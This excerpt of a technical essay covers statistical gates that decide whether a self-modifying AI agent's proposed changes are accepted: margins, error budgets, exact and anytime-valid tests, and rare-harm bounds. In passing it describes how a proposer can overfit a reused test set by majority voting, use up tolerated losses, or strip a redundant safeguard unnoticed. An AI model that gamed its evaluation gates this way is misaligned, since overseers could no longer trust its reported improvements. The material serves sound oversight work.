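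Either rule could accept the candidate that gained 8 points in success and lost 15 in refusal. Self-Harness's rule would accept it if the gain appeared on both task sets, and the Two-Gate rule would do so if few old tasks broke and the estimates were precise enough. Neither rule counts refusals unless somebody puts them into the reward or adds a set of harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher-stakes changes would need a stronger gate than one based on pass rates.

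### Thresholds are targets too

Thresholds arguably keep the weighted sum's fault in a milder form, because they limit the loss on each dimension but still allow it. Once a proposer learns that refusal may fall by 3 points, it has no reason to stop at 1. A candidate could gain 2 points in success, use up the full margin on refusal, retention and cost all at once, and still pass.

Requiring a lower bound to clear the margin helps somewhat. With a margin of 3 points and a standard error of 1 point, a candidate passes if its observed loss is no more than about 1.4 points. Its chance of passing then depends on its true loss as follows:

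| True loss | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 91% |
| 1 point | 64% |
| 2 points | 26% |
| 3 points | 5% |

Candidates whose true loss is most of what the margin allows therefore usually fail, but only because the test is imprecise. With four times as many tasks, a candidate with a true loss of 2 points passes 64% of the time, so a team that enlarges its tests should reconsider its margins too. It should also ask whether it would accept all the tolerated losses at once, since a proposer may eventually submit a change that has all of them.

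Schultzberg and colleagues also refuse a change if any success or guardrail metric is significantly worse. A candidate can be both non-inferior and significantly worse, for example when its true loss is 1.5 points, the margin is 3 and the test is very precise. They include this test partly to catch margins that are too generous. As samples grow, however, it comes close to forbidding any loss, and the decision rule is nearly the Pareto rule again. For an agent, a significant loss may work better as a signal that a person should review the trade-off than as an automatic refusal.

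Tolerated losses can also accumulate over a series of changes, as they did under the weighted sum, if the gate compares each candidate only with the incumbent. EGE prevents this by comparing primary dimensions with the incumbent but protected dimensions with a fixed reference version, so that the whole series shares a single margin. When the team wants a new reference, the new version must first pass a test against the old one, with its own tolerance. If $\epsilon$ is the current margin and $\rho_k$ the tolerance at the $k$th replacement, the total loss since the original reference is at most

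$$\epsilon + \sum_k \rho_k.$$

With a margin of 3 points and two replacements at 1 point each, refusal can't have fallen by more than 5 points, as long as all the bounds hold and the mix of test requests stays the same. This is one use for EGE's simultaneous bounds.

Thresholds can also be a poor guide for the search that produces candidates. Harmony Harness compared several ways of evolving a harness for both functionality and safety, scoring each by the share of tasks on which the agent achieved both. A hard constraint reached 60.0%, a weighted sum 70.0% and the full method 76.7%. The full method uses a Tchebycheff score, which judges a candidate by its largest weighted shortfall from the ideal and so pushes the search to improve the objective with that shortfall. All the scores are multiples of one thirtieth, so the gap between the top two may be only two tasks. The constraint probably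 did poorly because it gives the search no credit for safety beyond the required level. These results are not evidence against using a threshold at the gate to decide whether a finished candidate is acceptable.

Thresholds cannot protect a dimension that nobody measures, as Lonkar concedes of his own rule. *Masked Erosion* is about one such loss, the loss of redundant safeguards. Suppose an agent's harness contains two checks that each catch attempts to overwrite a user's files. If a candidate removes one, the measured scores might not fall, because the other still catches every attempt, and a small saving in cost may be enough to get the change accepted. A team can look for this by switching off each safeguard in turn during testing and checking that the other still works.

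## Setting the evidence threshold for one candidate

EGE's rule specifies which lower bounds must exceed which margins. The team must still choose the margins, the error level and the number of test tasks before anyone sees a result.

### The procedure in order

1. Write down the dimensions, the margins, the error level, the number of tasks and the formula for the decision.
2. Screen proposals on development data. The proposer may reuse these tasks as often as it likes, because nobody will treat the scores as evidence.
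3. Freeze the best candidate and the incumbent, and record a hash of each (a short code computed from the files), so that anyone can later check that the version in use is the version that took the test.
4. Only now draw the confirmation tasks, at random from the kind of work the agent will do.
5. Run both versions on the same tasks under the same settings.
6. Do the calculation once. Accept if the candidate meets every requirement, reject if it breaks a hard constraint or the data show that it misses a requirement, and otherwise record the result as inconclusive.

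The confirmation tasks can be used only once. If the proposer sees the results and repairs the candidate, Lonkar treats the repaired version as a new candidate that needs new tasks. He recommends logging which version was tested on which tasks and whether any result reached the proposer, since labelling a dataset "test" doesn't stop its results from leaking.

A team may also be tempted to run a few more tasks after an inconclusive result and test again. If it tests at the 5% level after 500 tasks and, if the result isn't significant, again after 1,000, it will accept a useless candidate about 8% of the time. A team that wants to test more than once has to plan for it and use a method designed for repeated testing.

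Wu and colleagues ran the whole sequence on an image classifier. In each round, their proposer trained three continuations of the current model at different learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and picked the one that did best on development images. The first pick beat the incumbent by 11.7 points on those images. On 25,000 fresh paired draws from a separate pool, it got 3,941 right that the incumbent got wrong, against 954 the other way, so it became the new incumbent. The second pick was 0.4 points better in development, but in confirmation it got 401 right that the incumbent got wrong, against 405 the other way, so it did not pass the gate and the incumbent stayed. On 12,804 further images, the rejected model was 0.04 points better than the incumbent, so rejecting it sacrificed almost no performance.

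Their confirmation step took about half a minute per candidate, compared with 70 minutes of training per round. For an agent that edits its own prompt, confirmation is the expensive part, because the edit takes only a minute to write and each test task may cost a dollar.

### Choosing the margins

The margin for a gain should be based on the cost of the change. In the running example, the candidate spends 30 cents more per task. If a resolved task is worth \$15 to the team, the candidate has to resolve 2 more tasks in every 100 to cover that cost, which gives the 2-point margin used in the last section. One-off costs raise the margin further. Spending \$7,500 on the switch, spread over 50,000 tasks, adds 15 cents per task, or another point.

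For a protected dimension, it helps to express the margin as a number of events. If the agent receives 1,000 harmful requests a month, a 3-point margin on refusal permits up to 30 more of them to succeed each month. If nobody on the team would defend that number, the margin is too wide. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of test requests needed, so the team will be under pressure to choose whatever margin the existing test can resolve, even if that means permitting a 10-point loss.

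### Choosing the error level

The customary 5% is a convention. We can instead work out the error level from the cost $C$ of accepting a bad candidate and the cost $M$ of missing a good one. Take the refusal test from the last section, with a margin of 3 points and a standard error of 1. Suppose half the candidates that reach it lose exactly 3 points and the other half lose nothing. The gate accepts when the observed change is at least $z$ standard errors above the limit of −3 points. With $d = 3$ for the distance between the two kinds of candidate in standard errors, the expected cost per candidate is

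$$\tfrac12\, C\,[1 - \Phi(z)] + \tfrac12\, M\,\Phi(z - d).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $C/M = \varphi(z-d)/\varphi(z) = e^{dz - d^2/2}$, and therefore

$$z = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{\ln(C/M)}{d}.$$

| Cost of a false acceptance ÷ cost of a missed improvement | Best error level | Chance of accepting a candidate that loses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 93% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 49% |

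On these assumptions, an error level of 5% is right when a false acceptance is about one and a half times as harmful as a missed improvement. If bad candidates outnumber good ones nine to one, the formula should use nine times the ratio of the two harms.

In the bottom row, a team that responds to a serious risk only by tightening the threshold rejects half the harmless candidates. With four times as many test requests, $d$ becomes 6, and the best gate for the same cost ratio has an error level below 0.01% and accepts about 99% of harmless candidates. A serious risk is therefore a reason to run a larger test as well as to set a stricter threshold.

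$C$ depends most on whether the team can undo the change. A bad prompt edit makes service worse for a few days until someone restores the old text. If a bad change leads the agent to send wrong invoices or delete records, restoring the old version doesn't undo the damage, and $C$ includes the harm from everything the agent does before someone notices. If the team can't bound $C$, the required error level approaches zero and no practical test can meet it. The team then has to remove the agent's permission to take the action or require a person to approve it. Lonkar suggests sorting changes into risk tiers before evaluation, from rewording up to changes in access to sensitive data or payments, with stricter margins and more checks for the higher tiers. Assigning tiers beforehand prevents anyone from lowering the tier of a candidate they have come to like.

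### A lower bound that makes few assumptions

EGE computes its lower bounds from Hoeffding's inequality, which needs independent tasks and scores with a known range, and nothing else. For each task $i$, let $d_i$ be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's. With scores between 0 and 1, each $d_i$ lies between −1 and 1. Let $\mu$ be the true average difference and $\bar d$ the average over $n$ tasks. The danger is that $\bar d$ overshoots $\mu$ by some amount $u$. For any $s > 0$, Markov's inequality gives

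$$\Pr(\bar d - \mu \ge u) \;\le\; e^{-snu} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(d_i - \mu)}\big].$$

Hoeffding's lemma puts a ceiling of $e^{s^2 w^2/8}$ on each expectation when the variable lies in an interval of width $w$. Here $w = 2$, so the ceiling is $e^{s^2/2}$ and the whole right-hand side is at most $e^{-snu + ns^2/2}$. This is smallest at $s = u$, which leaves

$$\Pr(\bar d - \mu \ge u) \le e^{-nu^2/2}.$$

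Setting the right-hand side equal to the permitted error $e$ and solving for $u$ gives the lower bound

$$L = \bar d - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/e)}{n}}.$$

The square root is the radius of the bound. Suppose the total error budget is 0.05 and there are four tests. EGE's allocation gives each test of the first candidate

$$e = \frac{3 \times 0.05}{\pi^2 \times 1^2 \times 4} \approx 0.0038,$$

and a radius of 0.05, or 5 points, then takes

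$$n = \frac{2 \ln(1/0.0038)}{0.05^2} \approx 4{,}460 \text{ pairs}$$

for each dimension. At \$2.30 per pair in the running example, that is about \$10,000 (tests that can share the same runs, such as success and cost, share the bill). EGE also asks for a second sample to check the evaluator itself, which a later section covers.

Even with 4,460 pairs, a good candidate won't pass reliably. A candidate with a true gain of 7 points, which is 5 points above the 2-point margin, passes only if its observed gain is at least 7 points, so it fails about half the time. Lonkar's remedy is to halve the radius, so that the 5 points above the margin cover both the radius subtracted in the formula and an equal shortfall from bad luck in the sample. This takes four times as many pairs, about 17,800, and the candidate then fails at most 0.4% of the time.

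A team content with 90% power needs fewer. Wu and colleagues give a sufficient number for a margin of zero. With $g$ for the distance between the true gain and the margin, and $\beta$ for the accepted chance of missing the candidate, their formula becomes

$$n > \frac{2}{g^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/e)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2,$$

which comes to about 12,000 pairs for $g = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

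These numbers are so large because Hoeffding's bound, like Wei and colleagues' bound of the same form, allows for two versions that disagree on every task. With the running example's 13% disagreement and a gain of 5 points, the normal approximation reaches the same 5-point radius at the same error level with about 360 pairs. Hoeffding's bound needs about twelve times as many, but it doesn't rely on an approximation. Lonkar mentions a compromise, the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance but still holds at every sample size. It would need about 1,600 pairs.

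### An exact test for pass-or-fail tasks

When each task is simply passed or failed, there is a test that needs no approximation and doesn't assume the worst about disagreement. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, the candidate alone solves 60 tasks and the incumbent alone solves 35. On the other 905 they do equally well. If the candidate were no better, each of the 95 disagreements would be at most as likely to go its way as a coin is to land heads. The one-sided p-value is the chance of 60 or more heads in 95 tosses:

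$$p = \sum_{w=60}^{95} \binom{95}{w} \frac{1}{2^{95}} \approx 0.007.$$

Wu and colleagues used this test for their image classifier. It requires the pairs to be independent, and the team must fix the number of pairs beforehand and run the test only once. On the same data, Hoeffding's lower bound at the 5% level is −5.2 points, which is too low to show that the change is an improvement.

The p-value of 0.007 means that a candidate no better than the incumbent would produce a split at least this lopsided in less than one in a hundred such tests. This is good evidence that the candidate solves more tasks of the kind sampled. It doesn't mean there is a 0.7% chance that the candidate is useless, because that chance also depends on how many useless candidates the proposer sends. The test doesn't measure refusals, or whether the 35 lost tasks mattered more to users than the 60 won. The result would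 still fail under the allocation above, where the threshold is 0.0038.

The exact test also doesn't establish that the gain reaches the 2-point margin, because it only compares the gain with zero. The observed gain is 2.5 points with a standard error of just under 1 point, so the 95% lower bound is about 0.9 points.

With enough tasks, almost any difference becomes detectable. If two versions disagree on 13% of tasks, a gain of 0.2 percentage points over 200,000 tasks gives roughly the same p-value as 60 against 35. At \$15 per resolved task, that gain is worth 3 cents per task, but the candidate costs 30 cents more to run on each task.

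In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored the result by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Moving the agents to a larger language model raised the average AUC by 0.0091, 7.1 standard errors from zero. But the standard deviation across identical runs was larger than that gain, at 0.0107, and a single run on the smaller model beat a single run on the larger one 28% of the time. On flights from a later year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code.

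### Tasks that come in groups and runs that differ

All these formulas assume that tasks are independent, but test tasks often come in batches from the same repository, and a prompt that suits one repository may help with every task in it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumes independence.

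For paired differences $d_{i,c}$ on task $i$ in group $c$, Miller's formula amounts to adding up the deviations within each group before squaring:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_{i,c} - \bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

Suppose the 1,000 pairs above came from 50 repositories with 20 tasks each, and the differences within a repository had a correlation of 0.1. The variance would rise by a factor of $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, leaving the equivalent of about 345 independent tasks. The lower bound on the gain would drop from 0.9 points to slightly below zero, and the p-value of 0.007 would no longer be valid. It is usually better to use more repositories and draw fewer tasks from each.

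Repeated runs of one task also form a group (documentation for the software library *evalci*, 2026), so ten runs on each of 100 tasks are not 1,000 independent observations.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They then searched different places, and only the second fixed the bug.

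Turning the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words) down to zero didn't remove the variation. It also lowered one agent's score, from 31.4% of tasks solved at its usual temperature to 20.4% at zero. So the gate should test the candidate at the settings it will have in use.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the full benchmark per agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. That deals only with the noise from rerunning the same 500 tasks. Another 500 might favour the other version. Miller separates the two sources. If each version attempts every one of $n$ tasks $K$ times, the variance of the measured difference is

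$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right),$$

where $\omega^2$ is how much the true difference varies from task to task, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average run-to-run variances of the two versions. Repetition shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Spending the same 1,980 runs per version on 1,980 different questions would lower it to 4.2. So if fresh tasks are available, a gate that cares about the average should prefer them to repeats. (Reliability on a given task is a separate dimension, and that does need repeats.)

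Sometimes there is only one task, such as a long job the agent will repeat. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that with three runs of each agent, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. For the differences they observed, a reliable comparison would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and grouped estimates to any number of systems, so they can be used when several frozen candidates are scored together on the same test.

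### Rare harms

For harms too rare to move an average, the gate can ask how high the rate could be, given how often the harm turned up. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no event in 3,000 runs, the upper bound on the event rate is 1 in 1,000. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could meet that bound and still cause ten harms a day. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes three million runs with no event, so preventing the worst outcomes has to depend mainly on permissions and other hard constraints.

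Publicly available safety tests have far fewer than 3,000 prompts. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a test of 520 prompts with no harmful output only puts an upper bound of about 1 in 174 on the rate of harmful output. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce no harmful output on a test of that size 59% of the time.

One harm in 3,000 runs raises the upper bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630, and getting it back to 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 runs in total with no second event. For a looser target, a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026) gives 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do. The team should decide in advance how many runs to do and how many events to tolerate. Otherwise it can keep adding runs until the ratio looks acceptable.

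Unfinished runs can make the bound too high or unreliable. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 runs hit the time limit, and nobody knows whether they would have ended in harm. The team would be guessing if it counted them all as harmless, but counting them all as harmful puts the upper bound at about 1.4%. *agent-risk* (2026) proves that if the unresolved share is too large for the limit the team wants to certify, no valid test has useful power at any sample size. The team then has to let the unfinished runs finish, because adding new ones won't help.

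Independence between runs matters even more here than for averages. If the 3,000 runs were 100 runs in each of 30 repositories, and the harm depends on something in the repository, such as a misleading configuration file, the evidence is closer to 30 clean runs, and the bound is nearly 10%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) lists a shared hidden cause as one way its assumptions about carrying test results over to deployment can fail.

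### Certifying a trained model or the way of training it

An agent that proposes to retrain its weights may be proposing to install a specific set of new weights or to use a particular training method from then on. Wu and colleagues point out that these two proposals need different evidence.

| What the gate would adopt | One paired observation | What the test can establish |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen checkpoint (one saved set of weights) | Both checkpoints attempt one fresh task | This checkpoint does better on such tasks |
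| A training procedure | Both procedures train a model from a fresh random start, and the evaluator scores the two models | The procedure produces better models on average |

Wu and colleagues' 25,000 draws gave overwhelming evidence for the first checkpoint. But the whole experiment is only one observation about the learning rate that produced it, because the proposer trained one model with that rate in that round. Certifying the procedure would take many training runs. Even with 30 pairs of runs, Hoeffding's bound is too loose to be useful, since its radius at the 5% level is about 45 points. Wu and colleagues' earlier experiments with several random starts were inconclusive, and they don't claim to have certified the procedure.

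The same distinction applies to memory. Testing an agent with a given set of notes evaluates only those notes. A new rule for writing notes is a procedure, so testing it means letting the agent build up notes from scratch several times and scoring the agent each time.

Picking one good result is much easier than showing that a method is good. In the flight-delay experiment, a few runs weren't enough to rank the agents, but taking the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program than taking one. Before choosing the best, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka threw out attempts that broke the task's rules about data. This step was essential because the rule-breaking runs, though only 10 of 312, included the seven highest scores.

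### Forecasting the effect of a change before testing it

Because confirmation takes a lot of resources, it helps to reject or repair bad candidates during screening. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) uses a language model to forecast what a change will do before anyone runs it. Its program, the Improvement Dynamics Model, reads the proposed code change, the parent agent's results and the history of earlier changes. For each coding task, it estimates the probability of four outcomes: the new agent solves the task, submits a patch that fails, does not finish, or submits nothing.

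The program adds up the chances of success to get a predicted score and subtracts its average error on past forecasts. If the result is below the parent's score, the proposer sees the forecast and gets one chance to revise the change. In one case, an edit to a prompt broke the syntax of a Python file, and the forecast gave every task an 88% chance of not finishing. The proposer repaired the file, and the resulting agent solved 11 tasks.

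The agent also rewrites the forecasting program every five rounds, and the new version replaces the old one only if it predicts the next five changes better. This gate uses fresh data but very few observations.

Xie and colleagues built this on the Hyperagents system and ran each method five times for 40 rounds. On 166 coding tasks not used in the search, the median gain over the first agent was 13.25 points with forecasts and 5.42 without. The average run used 170 million tokens with forecasts and 49 million without. At equal token budgets, the version with forecasts still scored 10.9% higher than plain Hyperagents on their measure of progress over the search.

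It is less clear that the forecasts caused the improvement, because revising a draft helps even without a forecast. The advantage over a version that revised every draft without forecasts was 4.4 on the same measure (multiplied by 100), with a 95% interval from −6.5 to 9.3. Five runs are too few to tell whether the forecasts helped. The forecasts are also still rough. In one example, an update reduced the forecaster's error score from 0.617 to 0.595, while giving each of the four outcomes a 25% chance would score 0.75.

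The Improvement Dynamics Model forecasts a new agent's task results, not its refusals or scope, and every new agent goes on to evaluation whatever the forecast. A team could still use such a forecaster to choose which candidates get a confirmation test. If this screening raised the share of good candidates from one in ten to one in two, the cost ratio in the formula for the error level would fall by a factor of nine, and the gate could use a less strict threshold for the same costs.

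## Keeping the error rate under control over many proposals

A gate can test every candidate correctly and still accept useless changes over a long series, because a 5% error level limits the chance of a mistake only in a single test. If a proposer sends only useless changes and the gate tests each on fresh tasks at that level, the chance of at least one acceptance is 40% after ten proposals and 87% after forty, by the same arithmetic as for the fifty useless prompts. After a hundred proposals, the gate will have accepted about five, and each of those will have become the incumbent that wrote later proposals.

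Most real series of proposals have a lower error rate than this, because a change that makes the agent clearly worse passes much less than 5% of the time. But changes that do nothing are easy to write, and they pass close to 5% of the time.

### How test data leak into later candidates

The calculation above assumes fresh tasks for every candidate. Reusing the same tasks is worse, because the proposer learns from each score it sees.

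Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no questions and a proposer knows none of the answers. It submits 100 candidates, each of which answers every question by coin flip, and it sees only their total scores. The best candidate gets about 59%, but the proposer can do much better by combining them. It keeps the answers of every candidate that got more than 100 questions right, reverses the answers of every candidate that got fewer than 100 right, and takes the majority answer to each question across all 100 sets. Each set is now right slightly more than half the time on this test, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The combined candidate gets about 71% on the test and 50% on any other questions.

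A stricter error level would not stop this candidate, because its score is about six standard errors above chance. An agent can do roughly the same thing without cheating, by keeping the prompt lines that coincided with good scores and dropping the others.

Lonkar cites *The reusable holdout*, a 2015 paper by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, which describes how to use a test set repeatedly by controlling how much information about it is revealed. His own procedure is simpler and draws new tasks for every candidate.

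New tasks are expensive, so a team may prefer to keep a large pool and draw from it at random for each test. Wu and colleagues prove that the test remains correct if the gate draws with replacement after the team has frozen the candidate, even when earlier candidates were tested on the same tasks. But the result describes performance on the pool only. The voting candidate does score 71% on its 200 questions, so new draws from those questions would confirm a gain that doesn't exist outside the pool. A larger pool makes this false gain smaller. With 50,000 questions, the same 100 submissions and the same vote would reach only about 51.4%.

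### Spending an error budget

To control errors over the series, the team first decides what chance it will tolerate of *ever* making a false acceptance, say 5%. This is the error budget. It then gives each test a share, and the shares must add up to no more than the budget. One schedule gives the $k$th test an error level of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)},$$

which never overspends, because $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$ and so

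$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \alpha_k = 0.05\left[\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) + \left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac13\right) + \cdots\right] = 0.05.$$

The significance level is 0.025 for the first test, 0.0083 for the second, 0.0042 for the third and 0.00045 for the tenth. The candidate in the last section that won 60 tasks and lost 35 had a p-value of 0.007, so it would pass as the first or second proposal but fail as any later one. It would need to win 65 of those 95 tasks to pass as the tenth.

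The tenth candidate may be just as good as the first, but a split of 60 to 35 is more likely to occur by luck at least once in ten attempts than in a single attempt, and the gate has no way to identify which result was due to luck.

If the team knows it will run 40 tests, it can give each an equal share, $0.05/40 = 0.00125$. The declining schedule gives the first five tests larger shares than this and all later tests smaller ones. It suits a series of unknown length, especially if the biggest improvements come early.

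The count $k$ goes up each time the gate opens a confirmation test, whatever the outcome. Refused candidates and interrupted tests use up their shares, and restarting the software must not reset the count to one. Wu and colleagues have the gate record the share as used before it reveals any test data. Candidates that the team drops based on development data don't use a share, so screening fifty ideas and running a confirmation test on one uses a single share.

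### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues first described their Statistical Gödel Machine in October 2025 and revised the work in 2026. Its gate issues every certificate of improvement within an error budget. Let $H_k$ be the event that the $k$th candidate tested is no better than the incumbent, and $A_k$ the event that the gate accepts it. The theorem has three conditions:

- The gate fixes the level $\alpha_k$ before it sees the test data.
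- The levels add up to at most $\delta$, however the series unfolds.
- Given everything known when the test begins, a candidate that is no better passes with probability at most $\alpha_k$.

Then the probability of ever accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent is at most $\delta$. The proof takes one line:

$$\Pr\Big(\bigcup_k (H_k \cap A_k)\Big) \;\le\; \sum_k \Pr(H_k \cap A_k) \;\le\; \sum_k \mathbb{E}[\alpha_k] \;\le\; \delta.$$

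The first step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The second step follows from averaging the third condition over everything that might have happened before the test.

The candidates may depend on each other in any way. A proposer can use every earlier result to design its next change, because once the team has frozen the candidate, whether it is an improvement is fixed, and fresh test data can't be biased towards it. The voting candidate broke the third condition because its author had used the test data to build it.

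If the team also keeps the same score and task distribution throughout, and installs exactly the versions it tested, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every accepted change is a real improvement in that score. Cai and colleagues add up errors in the same way to get a lower bound on the total gain. If five accepted changes have guaranteed minimum gains of 1, 2, 1, 3 and 1 points, the agent has gained at least 8 points in total, except with probability at most the sum of the error bounds for all the steps. If the mix of user tasks changes, they subtract an allowance for the drift.

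The theorem does not constrain how often the gate accepts changes, so a gate that rejects every proposal satisfies it. The theorem also covers only the score in the certificate, so refusal or cost could get worse with every accepted change unless they are tested separately. This kind of certificate establishes much less than the original Gödel machine's proof.

### A test that may be checked at any time

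The exact paired test allows one look, at a sample size fixed in advance. Wu and colleagues also use a test that the team may check after every task and stop whenever it likes. It works like a series of bets on the candidate. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and, before each task, bets a fraction $\lambda$ of its current wealth that the candidate will beat the incumbent. If $X_i$ is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on task $i$, the wealth after $n$ tasks is

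$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda X_i).$$

If the candidate is no better, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 40 at the first test's level of 0.025.

With $\lambda = 0.25$, the candidate that won 60 tasks and lost 35 turns the stake of 1 into $1.25^{60} \times 0.75^{35} \approx 28$. (The 905 ties leave the wealth unchanged.) That is below the threshold of 40, although the exact test would have accepted the candidate on the same data. This test needs stronger evidence because it lets the team check the results at any time. The team can therefore keep testing, which would have invalidated the exact test. If the candidate keeps winning and losing at the same rates,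 the wealth will reach 40 after roughly 110 more tasks.

Someone who bets too large a fraction of their money on a small advantage usually goes broke, even though the odds are favourable. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, where every observation is a win or a loss, betting a fraction of 0.2 makes wealth shrink in the long run if the true gain is below about 10 points. The test is still safe for such a candidate, but may never accept it. One remedy is to divide the stake among several fractions before the test starts and add up the results. Choosing the most profitable fraction afterwards is not allowed.

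### Experiments with the budget

The clearest demonstration of the Statistical Gödel Machine uses a tiny problem. A program approximates 36 integrals, and its only setting, which has seven possible values, is how finely it divides the range. A proposer makes 40 proposals in a row, each to move the setting up or down by one or two places. The score is the share of integrals the program gets within 0.001 of the right answer, so the true effect of every change is known. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 such series for each policy and screened each proposal with eight paired evaluations.

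| Policy | Series with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired evaluations per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept whatever passes screening | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screen, then test each candidate at the 5% level | None seen | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screen, then test within the error budget | None seen | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Refuse everything | None | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirmation produced no false acceptances in 2,000 series, though the true rate could still be as high as 0.19%, and it took 8.9 times as many evaluations. Confirming each candidate separately at the 5% level worked just as well with fewer evaluations, so this experiment supports confirmation on fresh data but not the budget. Screening alone ended only about 2 points lower, because later proposals undid many of its mistakes. When Wu and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 0.0001, screening alone made no false acceptances, and the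 gate only added evaluations.

The budget did make a difference in a second simulation, where about half the proposals were useless or harmful and the rest brought gains of various sizes. Testing each proposal separately at the 5% level led to a false acceptance in 3.4% to 4.0% of 40-round series, and the budget cut this to 0.15% to 0.20%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect. Separate tests accepted a harmful change in at most one series out of 2,000.

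The budgeted gate also accepted fewer real improvements. When the larger gains were 25 points, it accepted 5.0 good changes per series, against 5.4 for separate tests. When they were 10 points, it accepted 0.3 against 1.3, losing about three quarters of the good changes that separate tests accepted, and the mistakes it avoided were mostly harmless. For prompt edits that a team can easily reverse, separate tests may well be the better choice. A strict budget makes more sense where a single bad acceptance would do serious harm.

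In the image classifier run from the last section, the gate accepted one update and refused another. This provides little evidence about error control over many proposals. The refused candidate lost more images than it won, so a gate without a budget would have refused it too. The run does show that the whole procedure can be carried out on a real learning system for two rounds.

### A gate too slow for its own agent

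*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, July 2026) extended the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate to a coding agent called SEA. SEA keeps its language model frozen and proposes changes to its own harness, such as changing how many steps it may take before it has to start editing.

The extension deals with a problem that Wu and colleagues' theorem leaves out. An agent's changes can alter the situations it meets later, so a gain measured today may not carry over. SEA's gate therefore takes a lower bound on the gain, valid at every sample size, and subtracts a correction:

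$$\text{lower bound on the gain} \;-\; \varepsilon\, W_1 \;\ge\; -\text{tolerance}.$$

$W_1$ measures how far the distribution of scores has moved between the two versions, and $\varepsilon$ is how sensitive the agent's future tasks are to its own changes. For pass-or-fail scores, $W_1$ is the size of the gain or loss, so setting $\varepsilon = 0.5$ reduces a 5-point gain to 2.5 points before the gate allows for sampling error. Nobody knows the right value of $\varepsilon$, and Sengupta sets it by hand. Sengupta also leaves open whether the error guarantee still holds once the agent generates its own proposals and data.

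He also points out that a reasonable-looking schedule can exceed the error budget. If the $k$th test gets $\delta/(2k\ln^2(k+1))$, the shares add up to about 1.69 times the budget. Replacing the 2 with 3.39 brings the total within budget.

In practice the gate took too long, so Sengupta left it out of the main coding runs. A round with the gate lasted about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the rest of the system, because it had to run whole agents on long tasks several times. SEA's published gains on SWE-bench Verified therefore come from a system with this gate switched off.

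Sengupta ran the gate once without SEA's other mechanisms, and it accepted no changes. The agent solved 36 of 52 tasks in that run, compared with 29 in a control run with every mechanism off. Since the gate had changed nothing, Sengupta attributes the seven extra tasks to luck. The full system beat the same control by five tasks, also in a single run, so luck could explain that difference too.

### Slow decline without any false acceptance

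SEA's gate, like any gate with a non-inferiority margin, can accept changes that make the agent slightly worse. These losses add up over a series of changes if each candidate is compared only with the incumbent. An error budget can't prevent this, because accepting a change whose loss is within the margin doesn't count as a false acceptance.

Drug researchers call it bio-creep when each new drug is slightly worse than the last one approved, so the standard gradually falls. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) examined whether bio-creep would also affect medical software that updates itself under a change plan approved in advance. Their simulated software diagnoses a disease, and they score it on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears).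 An update is acceptable if it is better on one score and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

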